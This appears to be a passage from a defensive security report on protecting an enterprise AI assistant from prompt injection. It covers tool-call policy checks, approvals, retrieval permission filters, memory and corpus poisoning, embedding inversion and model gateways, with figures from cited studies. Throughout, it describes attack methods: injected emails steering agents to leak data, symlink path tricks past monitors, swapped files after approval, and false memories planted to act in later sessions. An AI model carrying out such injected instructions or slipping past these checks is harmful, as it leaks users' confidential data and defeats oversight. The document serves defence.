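Deep and colleagues also ran all the defences together without the output filter. In this test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked the bot's name or fragments of its instructions. The top score was 0.10, and leaking a single secret scores 0.30, so no secret came out verbatim. That is a surprisingly good result for defences that had each failed alone, and it fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that only the filter held. But it comes from one campaign of 500 rounds.

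Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends such testing. Its other main recommendation, keeping secrets out of prompts, doesn't require a product. If the mail server's password is in the harness and never enters the prompt, the assistant can't reveal it in any encoding. A fixed filter is still useful for strings with a known form, such as bank account numbers, but it can't recognise a paraphrase of a confidential clause.

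### Checking a proposed call

Suppose the model in the company assistant proposes a call to the mail tool, with a recipient, message text and an attachment. If the harness routes every such call through its checks, it can examine the call in several ways before running it.

The simplest check is whether the task needs the tool. The AgentDojo benchmark includes a defence in which a model reads the user's request and picks the necessary tools before the agent sees any outside text. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, this defence cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 4.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.0% to 72.4%. But a list of tools limits only which tools the agent can use, not how it uses them. An employee who wants a summary sent to a manager needs the mail tool, and once it is on the list, the agent can write to anyone.

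Application code can check the arguments of a tool call, which gives finer control than allowing or blocking the whole tool. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, which are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy at that point lets the agent read the last 20 emails and post to that one Slack account, but has no rule for sending email. Because the code blocks any call that matches no rule, the forwarding fails, while the summary is still posted.

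The code has to check what an argument refers to, because the text alone can be misleading. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that confined file deletions to a permitted folder. In 34 attempts, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led outside through a symbolic link, a file name that points to another location. Comparing only the text of the paths would have allowed all 34 attempts, but the monitor stopped them. A mailing list poses the same problem for the company assistant, because its address is inside the company but some of its members may not be.

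Other checks need information that isn't in the call. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the database before an airline agent changes it, for example to find out whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The rule that Palumbo and colleagues used against the injected document depends on what the agent has already read:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

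The code denies an action if the action sends something outside, depends on untrusted text and carries sensitive data. Other rules copy the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels from a document to anything derived from it. The same email to the same address could therefore be allowed before the assistant opens the supplier's untrusted message and the sensitive contract, but denied afterwards.

### Acting with the user's credentials

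The harness also determines whose permissions apply to a call. When the employee signs in, the harness can obtain a token that identifies them and present it to the mail server and the document store, which then apply that employee's permissions. The model never handles the token. In Uppala's proxy, a signed token specifies the agent's role, so a claim in the prompt to be the chief financial officer does not change which tools the agent can reach.

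When application code enforces permissions, each user needs a separate session. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smart-home agent that serves an owner, who may open the front door, and guests, who may not. Ji, Wu and colleagues joined an owner's harmless request to an attacker's demand to open the door, and found that the attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore injections. If each person's requests had run in a separate session with that person's credentials, the guest's session would have had no permission to open the door.

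Credentials don't help when the attacker's text arrives in an authorized user's session. The supplier's email arrives in the employee's session, so any call it triggers carries the employee's token.

### Policy engines, and who writes the rules

As rules accumulate, it becomes difficult to review them when they are scattered through a program. A policy engine is a separate component that receives a description of a proposed action and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source engine, with its own rule language, Rego, as *ArGen* (2025) describes. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, is a language built around permit and forbid rules. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each rule covers a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, with optional conditions. A Cedar rule for the company assistant might look like this:

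```
permit (
  principal in Group::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource
)
when { resource.domain == "ourcompany.example" };
```

Here the resource is the recipient's mailbox. A schema lists the attributes and actions that exist, so Cedar's validator can reject a rule that misspells `domain` before the rule is used. The engine only returns a decision, so the harness must request one before every call and act on it. Some systems, such as *AgentGuard* (2026), add a third outcome, which is to send the call for review.

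Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, tries to fit the rules to each request. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's words and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Injected text could cause this model to add a permission, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. The new policy needs approval if it permits anything the old one blocked. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically.

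The check on each call is deterministic, but a model writes the rules, and the result depends on how well it writes them. Yu and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a 26-billion-parameter open model both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues work for a company and were comparing Progent with their own system, but their explanation of the failures is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. A policy based on the user's request could not specify the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed the check.

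An organisation can instead translate its existing policy once and keep the result. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to turn system prompts, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar rules. The resulting rules can allow actions the policy forbids or block actions it permits.

Yu and colleagues found that their model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that perform it. When they switched off their checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules could never work properly. A model can also make a rule too permissive. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model writing Rego left out ownership conditions, such as "their own records", 60% of the time, until the researchers added a check for them.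 This error is harder to notice than a rule that blocks everything, because no one complains when a rule lets all employees read each other's records.

### Asking a person

Code can also hold an action until someone approves it. The model then no longer decides whether to ask, as it does when the prompt tells it to ask first. In the airline tests by Yu and colleagues, 61% of the blocked calls were blocked because the customer had not confirmed the action, although the prompt already required confirmation.

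Approval works only if people read what they approve, so it helps to ask for it rarely. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates widened the permissions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each of those expansions, the attack success rate fell to zero. That is an optimistic estimate, because a reviewer in an experiment is there to look for bad rules, while an employee is trying to finish other work. Shi and colleagues themselves warn that users may approve things they shouldn't.

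The approval also has to cover exactly what will run. An early version of the system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tied each approval to a description of the action. An agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run it. In two of seven such tests, this deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the program that runs the file compare its bytes with the approved ones immediately before running it, and none of the seven altered files ran. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made approvals single-use.

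Before the company assistant sends a message, the employee should see the actual recipient, text and attachments, and their approval should allow that message to be sent only once. If the screen shows the model's description of the message instead, an attacker who manipulates the model can also manipulate that description.

### Separating the proposal from the action

Jing's full system divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts actions but cannot carry them out, because a separate executor holds the real privileges. A policy gate allows each action, denies it or asks for approval. The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action. An auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

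The 313 test cases include 54 ordinary tasks, 122 disguised dangerous commands, and attempts to tamper with approvals. The attack figures cover the 117 disguised commands that could run. Each test starts with the command already proposed, so it measures the controls, not the model's resistance to injection.

| Configuration | Attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
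| Fixed rules on the text of the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Policy gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Most of the last improvement comes from sandboxing, an old technique in which the operating system limits what a program can access. The gate missed attacks because there are many ways to write the same file name, and a program can delete a file without using the command that the rules look for. The sandbox applies its limits when the program tries to access the file, whatever name or command it uses. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the policy layer had let through, so separating the roles did not by itself produce the low figure.

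The sandbox also caused the refusals, blocking 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, mostly because it did not allow work in a temporary folder that the gate permitted. This looks like a configuration error that a team could fix rather than an unavoidable effect of tighter security.

The 7.7% figure is partly simulated, because Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree mostly by luck, since the five attacks that succeeded were not the five that the simulation predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, outside the area the sandbox was supposed to protect.

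Jing also asked three models to judge 150 of the cases and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. By that count, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them. These figures overstate the problem for any product in which a person decides whether to approve such requests. GPT-6 Astra requested approval in about a third of all calls. The figures for the gate rely on the same assumption.

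### A correct check on a rule that is too broad

Suppose the company lets its assistant send messages to colleagues and to any supplier in its vendor register. This rule is sensible because purchasing staff regularly write to suppliers. The supplier's email about the late delivery contains an injected instruction to send the other quotes the company received for the same part. The assistant finds a competitor's quote, and the model proposes a message to the supplier with that quote attached.

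The supplier receives a competitor's prices even though every check works as its programmer intended. The mail tool is on the permitted list, the recipient is in the vendor register, and the text contains no string that the output filter matches. The employee's credentials allow access to the competitor's quote because comparing quotes is part of the job.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Other tests have measured this limit. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, no payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rule allowed. Leong's monitor never let an agent delete a file outside the permitted folder, but an agent with a valid token caused deletions inside the folder in 31 of 42 trials.

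*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the contest's checking software, compares two levels that used that software and the same model. With a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. With a policy that granted no capabilities and set a spending limit of zero, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but an agent that isn't allowed to do anything is easy to secure. The permissive level is more informative, because the software was running there too and still allowed 581 of the 586 calls that reached it.

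A narrower rule would stop the leak to the supplier by letting the assistant write only to people the employee named in the request, in this case the manager. But if the employee next asks it to reply to whoever wrote about the delay, the address comes from the email, and the rule blocks a legitimate reply. Yu and colleagues used a rule of this kind for payments, and it refused a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Their rules lowered completion of ordinary banking tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%, and the loss in their other AgentDojo tests reached 76 percentage points. Palumbo and colleagues saw completion fall from 79.0% to 32.2% under a strict policy on information flow, and to 57.3% under one that checks individual arguments. A team can usually make a rule strict enough to stop a given attack, but the rule may also block so many ordinary tasks that the assistant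 is no longer useful.

Narrowing the rule also can't catch harm that doesn't show in the fields it checks. Several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one, as when an agent splits a large payment into small ones and the code checks each separately. A rule that counts earlier payments would catch that, but a rule that catches false statements is harder to write. If the supplier's email leads the model to conclude that the contract allows no penalty for late delivery, the assistant will use the correct tool and credentials to send the correct manager a wrong summary.

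## What can be enforced where documents are retrieved?

The retrieval component selects the documents that go into the prompt, so it acts before the model reads the contract, the supplier's email or anything else a search returned. The harness acts later, when it checks what the model proposes. The retrieval component can enforce a stated rule about who may read which document, and injected text can't change that rule, but no similar rule can determine whether a document is deceptive.

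### From a folder of documents to a prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. Each step below can include a control, and the first two steps happen before anyone asks a question.

1. **Splitting.** A program copies the company's documents and splits them into chunks, often of a few hundred words. It can refuse documents from unapproved sources, and it can attach to each chunk a list of the people and groups allowed to read it.
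2. **Embedding.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector database stores the vector with the text and the list of readers. The company can restrict who reads from this database and who writes to it.
3. **Searching.** The employee asks whether the contract allows a penalty. The same embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the database finds the chunks with the nearest vectors. A permission filter can limit the results to chunks this employee may read.
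4. **Ranking.** A second model often reorders the results by reading each chunk alongside the question. A classifier can drop passages that look like instructions.
5. **Inserting.** The harness pastes the best few chunks into the prompt. It can check the permissions once more and label each chunk with its source.

The search ranks chunks by relevance, regardless of who is asking. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 documents from three simulated departments in one store. When a user from one department asked about another's documents, an unfiltered search returned some of them at least 98% of the time, while a search with a permission filter never did.

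Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompts containing injections, such as a false claim to hold another role. Without the filter, 80% of these retrieved another department's data when the agent's loop ran in the user's client, and 62% when it ran on the server. The injections probably contributed little, since ordinary questions retrieved such data even more often. With the filter, none of the 90 succeeded, because it identifies the user by the login token. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. It worked in both setups, but someone who tampers with the client can call an unfiltered search, so they recommend running the loop on the server.

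### Filtering before or after the search

A system can search only the chunks the user is allowed to read, or search everything and then remove what the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose an employee is allowed to read 5% of the documents, and permission is unrelated to relevance. If the system filters after searching, ten results contain 0.5 readable ones on average, and the chance that none is readable is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The system would have to fetch 200 results to get ten readable ones on average.

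In a real company, the documents an employee may read are related to the documents relevant to their questions. Purchasing staff mostly ask about purchasing documents, which they can read, so the loss is usually smaller. It can be larger, for instance when an employee asks about a dispute on which the legal department holds nearly all the files.

Arceo and Narsing tested a system that fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and filtered them afterwards. With 100 chunks in the collection, it found all five of the best chunks the user was allowed to read. With 1,000 chunks it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. The share fell in exact inverse proportion to the size of the collection. Real documents would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the downward trend is more informative than the figures. Databases that apply the filter during the search still found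 all five as the collection grew.

Filtering well takes some engineering. Most vector databases link each vector to its near neighbours in a graph. Instead of comparing the question with every vector, the search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Chunks the user can't read take up places in that list. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) estimates that the list has to grow by the ratio of all chunks to readable ones, which makes it 20 times as long for our employee. Some systems therefore test permissions while they move through the graph. If the readable set is already known and is below about 0.5% of the collection, searching only that set is faster still, according to *RACORN* (2026).

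Filtering after the search is also less secure, because the database has already returned text the user isn't allowed to see, and one faulty line of code can let it into the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates a filter after the search as insufficient on its own, but uses it as a second check behind a filter in the search itself. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute also advise limiting the query to what the user has permission to see.

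The numerical evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, calls late checks far riskier and cites an experiment in which leaks fell from 0.2% of 1,000 queries to zero when the filter moved into the database. That experiment, from Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), simulated bugs in the application's filter but assumed that the database's filter had none, so the zero follows from the assumption. Arceo and Narsing's filter also leaked nothing when it ran after the search. The advice still seems right, because a database can apply one rule to every query, while programmers have to remember to include the filter in each new piece of application code.

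A learned filter is a poor substitute for a list of permitted users, which can be checked without any judgement. *ARBITER* (2025) uses language models to judge whether a user's role permits access. When it checked only the outputs, it was right 82% of the time with Qwen2.5 and 52% of the time with DeepSeek-R1. Checking inputs as well improved the results.

### Permissions that go stale

The filter usually checks a copy of the permissions. The program that splits the documents copies the permissions into the index from the system where the company keeps its documents, such as Microsoft's SharePoint. If a manager withdraws an employee's access to a contract at 9 a.m. and the program next runs at midnight, the assistant can keep quoting the contract to that employee for 15 hours.

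Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes this delay in a project for a customer with highly sensitive files. The engineers suggest indexing more often, or whenever SharePoint reports a permission change. The customer accepted a delay with a known limit.

Group membership can go stale separately from the access list attached to each document. Azure AI Search looks up the user's groups when a query arrives, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, so removing someone from the purchasing group should take effect fairly quickly, even if the documents' access lists are old. Amazon's Bedrock works out a user's groups from data it has already collected, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, so a removal there takes effect only after the next collection.

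A deterministic filter can also have a bad default. In two preview versions from 2025, Azure AI Search returned every document if an application used a service key and left out the user's token. Since November 2025, the same request has returned no protected documents. Microsoft also warns that the service may not enforce permissions beyond the first 1,000 entries on a SharePoint file. If the service can't evaluate permissions at all, it returns an error, which is safer than a partly filtered list.

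### Separate indexes and shared caches

A firm that sells the assistant to several customers can give each one its own index. A search in one index can't return another customer's documents, even if a filter is wrong, but the application still has to open the right index. Separate indexes work well here because customers have few documents in common.

Separate indexes suit departments of one company less well, because their permissions overlap. A chunk that three departments may read has to go into three indexes, and ten groups can form up to 1,023 combinations. In an example from Han and colleagues with 10,000 vectors and only three roles, a separate index for each role takes 1.5 times the storage. Their method copies only the most useful blocks, up to a storage limit, and filters the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps separate storage for the most restricted documents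 and filters everything else.

A shared semantic cache can undo this separation. To save money, some applications store earlier answers and reuse one when a new question's vector is similar enough. If a finance director asks about the supplier's credit rating and someone in purchasing later asks nearly the same question, the cache could return the director's answer without a search, so the permission filter would never run.

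An attacker can also plant answers in a shared cache. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious prompts until their vectors were close enough to match those of ordinary questions. Other users who asked those questions then received the answers to the attacker's prompts, with a hit rate of 86%. The weakness is hard to remove because a semantic cache is useful only if different wordings match. Giving each user a separate cache would stop both problems, but employees could no longer reuse answers produced for each other.

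### What an attacker can learn from stored vectors

Some companies store vectors without the original text and assume that nobody can recover the text from them. Elaasar and Lopes tested this assumption in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), with an attacker who has stolen vectors and can send text to the same public embedding model. One model guesses the text behind a vector. A second model compares the guess's vector with the stolen one and revises the guess, up to five times.

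With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. With an embedding model from Mistral, it recovered 31.6% and 18.5%. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than a typical chunk, so these results don't suggest that an attacker could recover half of a company's contracts word for word. The health prompts were questions about health in general, often with repetitive wording, and included no patient records. But a short text can be sensitive, and many of the inexact guesses were close in meaning to the original.

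Researchers have tried to both hide vectors and enforce permissions. In these schemes, a trusted server transforms the vectors with a secret key for each access policy, and transforms authorised queries in the same way. One variant attaches a marker of length *M* to every vector, with the markers for different policies at right angles to each other. If the original vectors have length 1, the similarity score before rescaling is at least *M*² − 1 for a query and a document under the same policy, and at most 1 otherwise. Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one if *M*² > 2. This guarantees only the order, so an employee who may read six documents and asks for ten results would still get four forbidden ones unless the system also sets a minimum score.

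Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) found in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* that such schemes separated policies well in ordinary searches. But a user with a few hundred pairs of original and transformed vectors could work out the transformation and recover other originals. To get those pairs for a forbidden policy, the user would have to collude with the database's operator. Such collusion is hard to arrange, but it is also one of the situations in which hiding the vectors would be most useful.

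Deleting a vector may leave it on the disk. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost Vectors* that three implementations of the usual graph index only marked the record as deleted, so anyone with access to the raw files could still recover the vector. They propose encrypting the vectors and discarding the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors.

### Poisoned documents

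Permission filters protect confidentiality by keeping documents from people who may not read them, but they don't protect integrity, which here means keeping planted content out of what the model relies on. The employee in purchasing is allowed to read the supplier's email, so the filter correctly returns it, including the injected paragraph. A company should restrict who adds documents to the collection, but the assistant is of little use to purchasing if it can't read mail from suppliers.

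A planted document can mislead the model without containing an instruction. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) wrote one fluent false document for each test question and added it to a collection of 8.8 million passages. The search returned the false document among its top ten results 81.3% of the time, and the model gave the attacker's answer 54.8% of the time. For the company assistant, such a document might state that the contract allows no penalty for late delivery. Qian's attacker knew the question in advance, but a supplier that has delivered late could guess that someone will ask the assistant about penalties.

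The share of a collection that an attacker has planted is a poor measure of the danger, though studies of poisoning often emphasise how small it is. The model reads only the top few results, so ten well-written fakes can fill a top-ten list however many genuine documents rank below them. In *CamoDocs* (2026), 1,000 planted documents made up 0.019% of a collection of 5.2 million. They targeted 100 questions, with ten documents for each, or about two per million. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) makes the related point that a planted page can push out genuine evidence before the model follows any instruction. Adding more fakes can backfire, though, because a dense cluster of similar documents is easier for a filter to spot.

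Ordinary document processing also hinders attackers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) explains that PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, builds each passage from two parts, one that helps the search find it and one that steers the answer. If the document is split between those parts, the retrieved chunk may be harmless. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks did much worse after splitting and reranking, but a new attack designed for the whole pipeline did substantially better. Defences trained into models similarly failed against adaptive attacks.

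In Qian's tests of defences against poisoning, combining defences in the search and in the model cut the attacker's success rate from over half to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long. The strongest combination cut the success rate to 21.3%. None of these defences gives the kind of guarantee that a permission filter gives.

### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save notes about the user in one session and search them in later ones. If injected text gets into those notes, it can affect the assistant long after the original document has left the prompt.

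*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker who controls only a document can make an assistant save a false memory that affects later sessions. The tests used six models from spring 2026 and 700 pairs, each made of a realistic document and a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. The researchers then opened a new session without the document and checked whether a saved memory came back and changed what the assistant did.

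When the model chose what to remember, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories aimed at later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Once such a memory was saved, later requests on a related subject retrieved it at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. From document to action, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones. It also worked in 24 of 25 manual tries on the public websites of both ChatGPT and Claude, but Pulipaka and colleagues chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this isn't a typical success rate.

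Telling the model not to save memories from documents was an unreliable defence. With the best such prompt, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false memories about preferences and conversation, down from 95.0%. When the attacker adapted to the prompt, the share rose to 64.6%.

The software that manages the memory matters as well. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of 93 runs was a series of 3 to 35 office tasks, every one in a fresh session. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task, so it could affect later tasks only through memory. With wording optimised for each system, the results were:

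| Memory system | Saved the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti saved the text every time but retrieved it least often. It stores whole episodes, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the instruction. This looks like a lucky side effect of the design, which makes it unreliable as a control.

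In every system, the attack succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. With A-MEM, it succeeded in 19.4% of first sessions and 44.0% of later tasks. A monitor that checked for bad actions only in the first session would therefore miss most of the harm. Text that a stranger wrote in a tool result can later appear to be the user's own preference.

Removing the original entry may not be enough either. The agent sometimes wrote the attacker's instruction into memory again after acting on it, and with A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained the attacker's text included a later copy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that ordinary deletion also often leaves behind summaries and vectors made from the deleted record.

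These runs started with an empty memory, which made the attack easier. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from different settings, the attack reached at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, at least one later task went wrong in 45% of runs.

A permission filter can't catch a poisoned memory, because the memory belongs to the person who is asking. Keeping a separate memory for each employee at least confines the damage to one person's assistant. Code could also require approval before the assistant saves text from outside sources, but only if the system tracks where each piece of text came from.

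### Once the text is in the prompt

A filter in the document search covers every search that goes through it, but not files the employee attaches to the chat or mail the assistant fetches with its mail tool. The filter also depends on correct data from elsewhere. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that the login system matches each token to the right user and that nobody can change a document's ownership label.

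The filter has no effect on a chunk already in the prompt. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it reads, so they check permissions before building the prompt. If the employee loses access to the contract halfway through a conversation, its clauses stay in the conversation history unless the harness checks permissions again at each turn. The filter also can't prevent the leak described earlier, of a competitor's quote to the supplier, because the employee is allowed to read that quote.

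## What can a gateway see and stop at the request boundary?

A gateway between the harness and the model can read the whole prompt, including the contract clauses and the supplier's email that the harness pasted in, and block it. A gateway in front of the mail server can do the same with the assistant's outgoing messages. This lets a company apply one rule to a hundred applications without each team writing its own check. But a gateway has only the traffic to base its decisions on, and it collects keys and prompts that attackers want.

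### In front of models or in front of tools

PayPal runs one gateway of each kind. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe its Cosmos LLM Gateway, which controls the models a program may call, while a separate MCP Hub controls the tools. The two positions give access to different things:

| | In front of models | In front of tools |
|---|---|---|
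| Caller's identity | The credential sent with the request | The credential sent with the call |
| Prompt | All of it, including retrieved text | None of it |
| Model's reply | All of it | None of it |
| Tool name | As the model proposes it | As the harness sends it |
| Arguments | As the model proposes them | As the harness sends them, if the gateway opens the message body |
| Tool's result | When the harness adds it to the next prompt | Before the harness receives it |

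A model gateway can read the supplier's injected paragraph and the message the model proposes to send, but it can't detect whether the harness sent, changed or blocked that message. A tool gateway receives the message the harness actually sends and can stop it, but has no access to the email that prompted it.

The caller's identity may also not show which person is behind a request. At PayPal, a business application presents a credential that identifies the application, so the gateway would see "the company assistant" and not the employee in purchasing, and PayPal's per-person rules don't apply to that traffic. For platforms that act on behalf of users, a separate service checks proof that the user has signed in and issues a signed token naming both the user and the platform. The platform can't choose which user the token names, and the token expires no later than the user's sign-in does.

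### Making the gateway unavoidable

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, so routes that bypass it have to be blocked. The company can configure its mail server to accept connections only from the tool gateway. If the harness then tries to connect directly, because of a bug or because an attacker has taken it over, the mail server refuses the connection.

PayPal uses credentials to keep applications from calling models without going through the gateway. Applications hold only internal credentials, and the gateway adds the vendor's credential after approving a request, so an application that bypasses the gateway has no key the vendor would accept. A developer could still send company text to the same vendor through a personal account. Preventing that would require a network rule that blocks connections to the vendor from anywhere except the gateway.

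### One request through PayPal's gateway

PayPal built its gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy. By September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests a day. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. Envoy receives the request and holds its body, because the name of the model is in the body.
2. A separate control service authenticates the caller, looks up the model and checks whether the caller may use it. A forbidden model produces the same "not found" reply as one that doesn't exist, so callers can't use the replies to discover hidden models.
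3. The control service obtains the vendor's credential and checks rate limits and budgets. For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway also inspects the prompt before it leaves the company.
4. A small program inside Envoy translates the request into the vendor's format, and Envoy sends it.
5. The reply streams back through the same program, which translates each piece and counts the tokens.
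6. When the reply ends, the control service calculates its price and records the spending.

Security engineers distinguish the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. PayPal's decision point is the rule engine Open Policy Agent. The control service gathers facts, such as the caller's place in the organisation and spending so far, and passes them to the engine. Because the engine changes nothing itself, PayPal could run its old and new engines side by side and confirm that they agreed before switching. Administrators can also preview what a proposed rule would do.

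The separation creates a problem when an update fails. If a copy of the gateway can't load the latest rules, it keeps using the last version that worked. That is better than having no rules, but the copy would still allow access that an administrator has just withdrawn.

In a benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and at most 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. That is negligible next to a model that takes seconds to answer. But the benchmark used a simulated model and covered only authentication, model lookup, credentials and rewriting. It did not measure how long content inspection takes.

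PayPal designed its gateway to reject every request when the control service is down, and to keep handling requests when the service that collects metrics is down. This is sensible because an attacker could otherwise switch off the access rules by overloading the control service. But it also means a gateway fault can stop every application behind it. In April 2026, LiteLLM, the company behind a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, fixed a bug that froze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds when its database became unreachable. During these freezes, Kubernetes, which restarts programs that stop responding, killed the gateway, so a brief database fault took down the whole service for some customers.

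### What fixed rules can do

A gateway can authenticate callers, enforce quotas and match patterns deterministically. Authentication identifies the caller regardless of what is in the prompt. The gateway can also use a list of permitted tools to hide all others from the model, as Uppala's proxy did.

Quotas limit how much damage a stolen credential or a runaway agent can do. PayPal keeps one counter per person, model and period, and treats each budget as a sum over those counters:

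utilisation = (spending on the models the budget covers) / (limit)

The gateway blocks requests for the covered models when utilisation, which is spending divided by the limit, reaches 1. Suppose an employee has spent $70 this month on one model and $35 on another from the same family. If an administrator sets a monthly limit of $100 for the family, utilisation is already 1.05, so the next request fails. To avoid such surprises, PayPal first runs new rules in shadow mode, which records the requests they would have blocked without blocking them.

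A quota is a weak defence against prompt injection, since forwarding the contract takes only one message. It can slow an attacker who needs hundreds of tries, unless the attacker spreads them over many employees, each with a separate quota.

Pattern rules can find data with a known form, such as payment card numbers. PayPal's gateway can then block the request, mask the sensitive part or replace it with a realistic substitute in the same format. Masking can spoil the task, because a model can't apply an age limit to a hidden date of birth. When the gateway uses a substitute, it restores the original value in the model's reply. Substitution keeps the real value from the model's vendor but wouldn't keep it from the supplier, because the gateway restores it before the harness receives the model's proposed message.

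Patterns fail when the meaning depends on context. A date may be a delivery date in one sentence and a customer's date of birth in the next. PayPal therefore adds a trained detection model. Sasidharan and colleagues say the model's accuracy varies with the type of data, so it reduces exposure but does not guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

### How learned filters work

An input classifier checks the text sent to the model, and an output classifier checks the reply. Each typically scores the text, for instance between 0 and 1, and the gateway blocks text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. If the scores of attacks and ordinary text overlap, every threshold will miss some attacks, block some ordinary text, or both.

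Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-documented filters at the request boundary. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and block, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The output classifier scores a reply while it is being written, so it can stop the reply partway through. In Anthropic's 2025 tests on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. A version from January 2026 uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This version refused 0.05% of production traffic.

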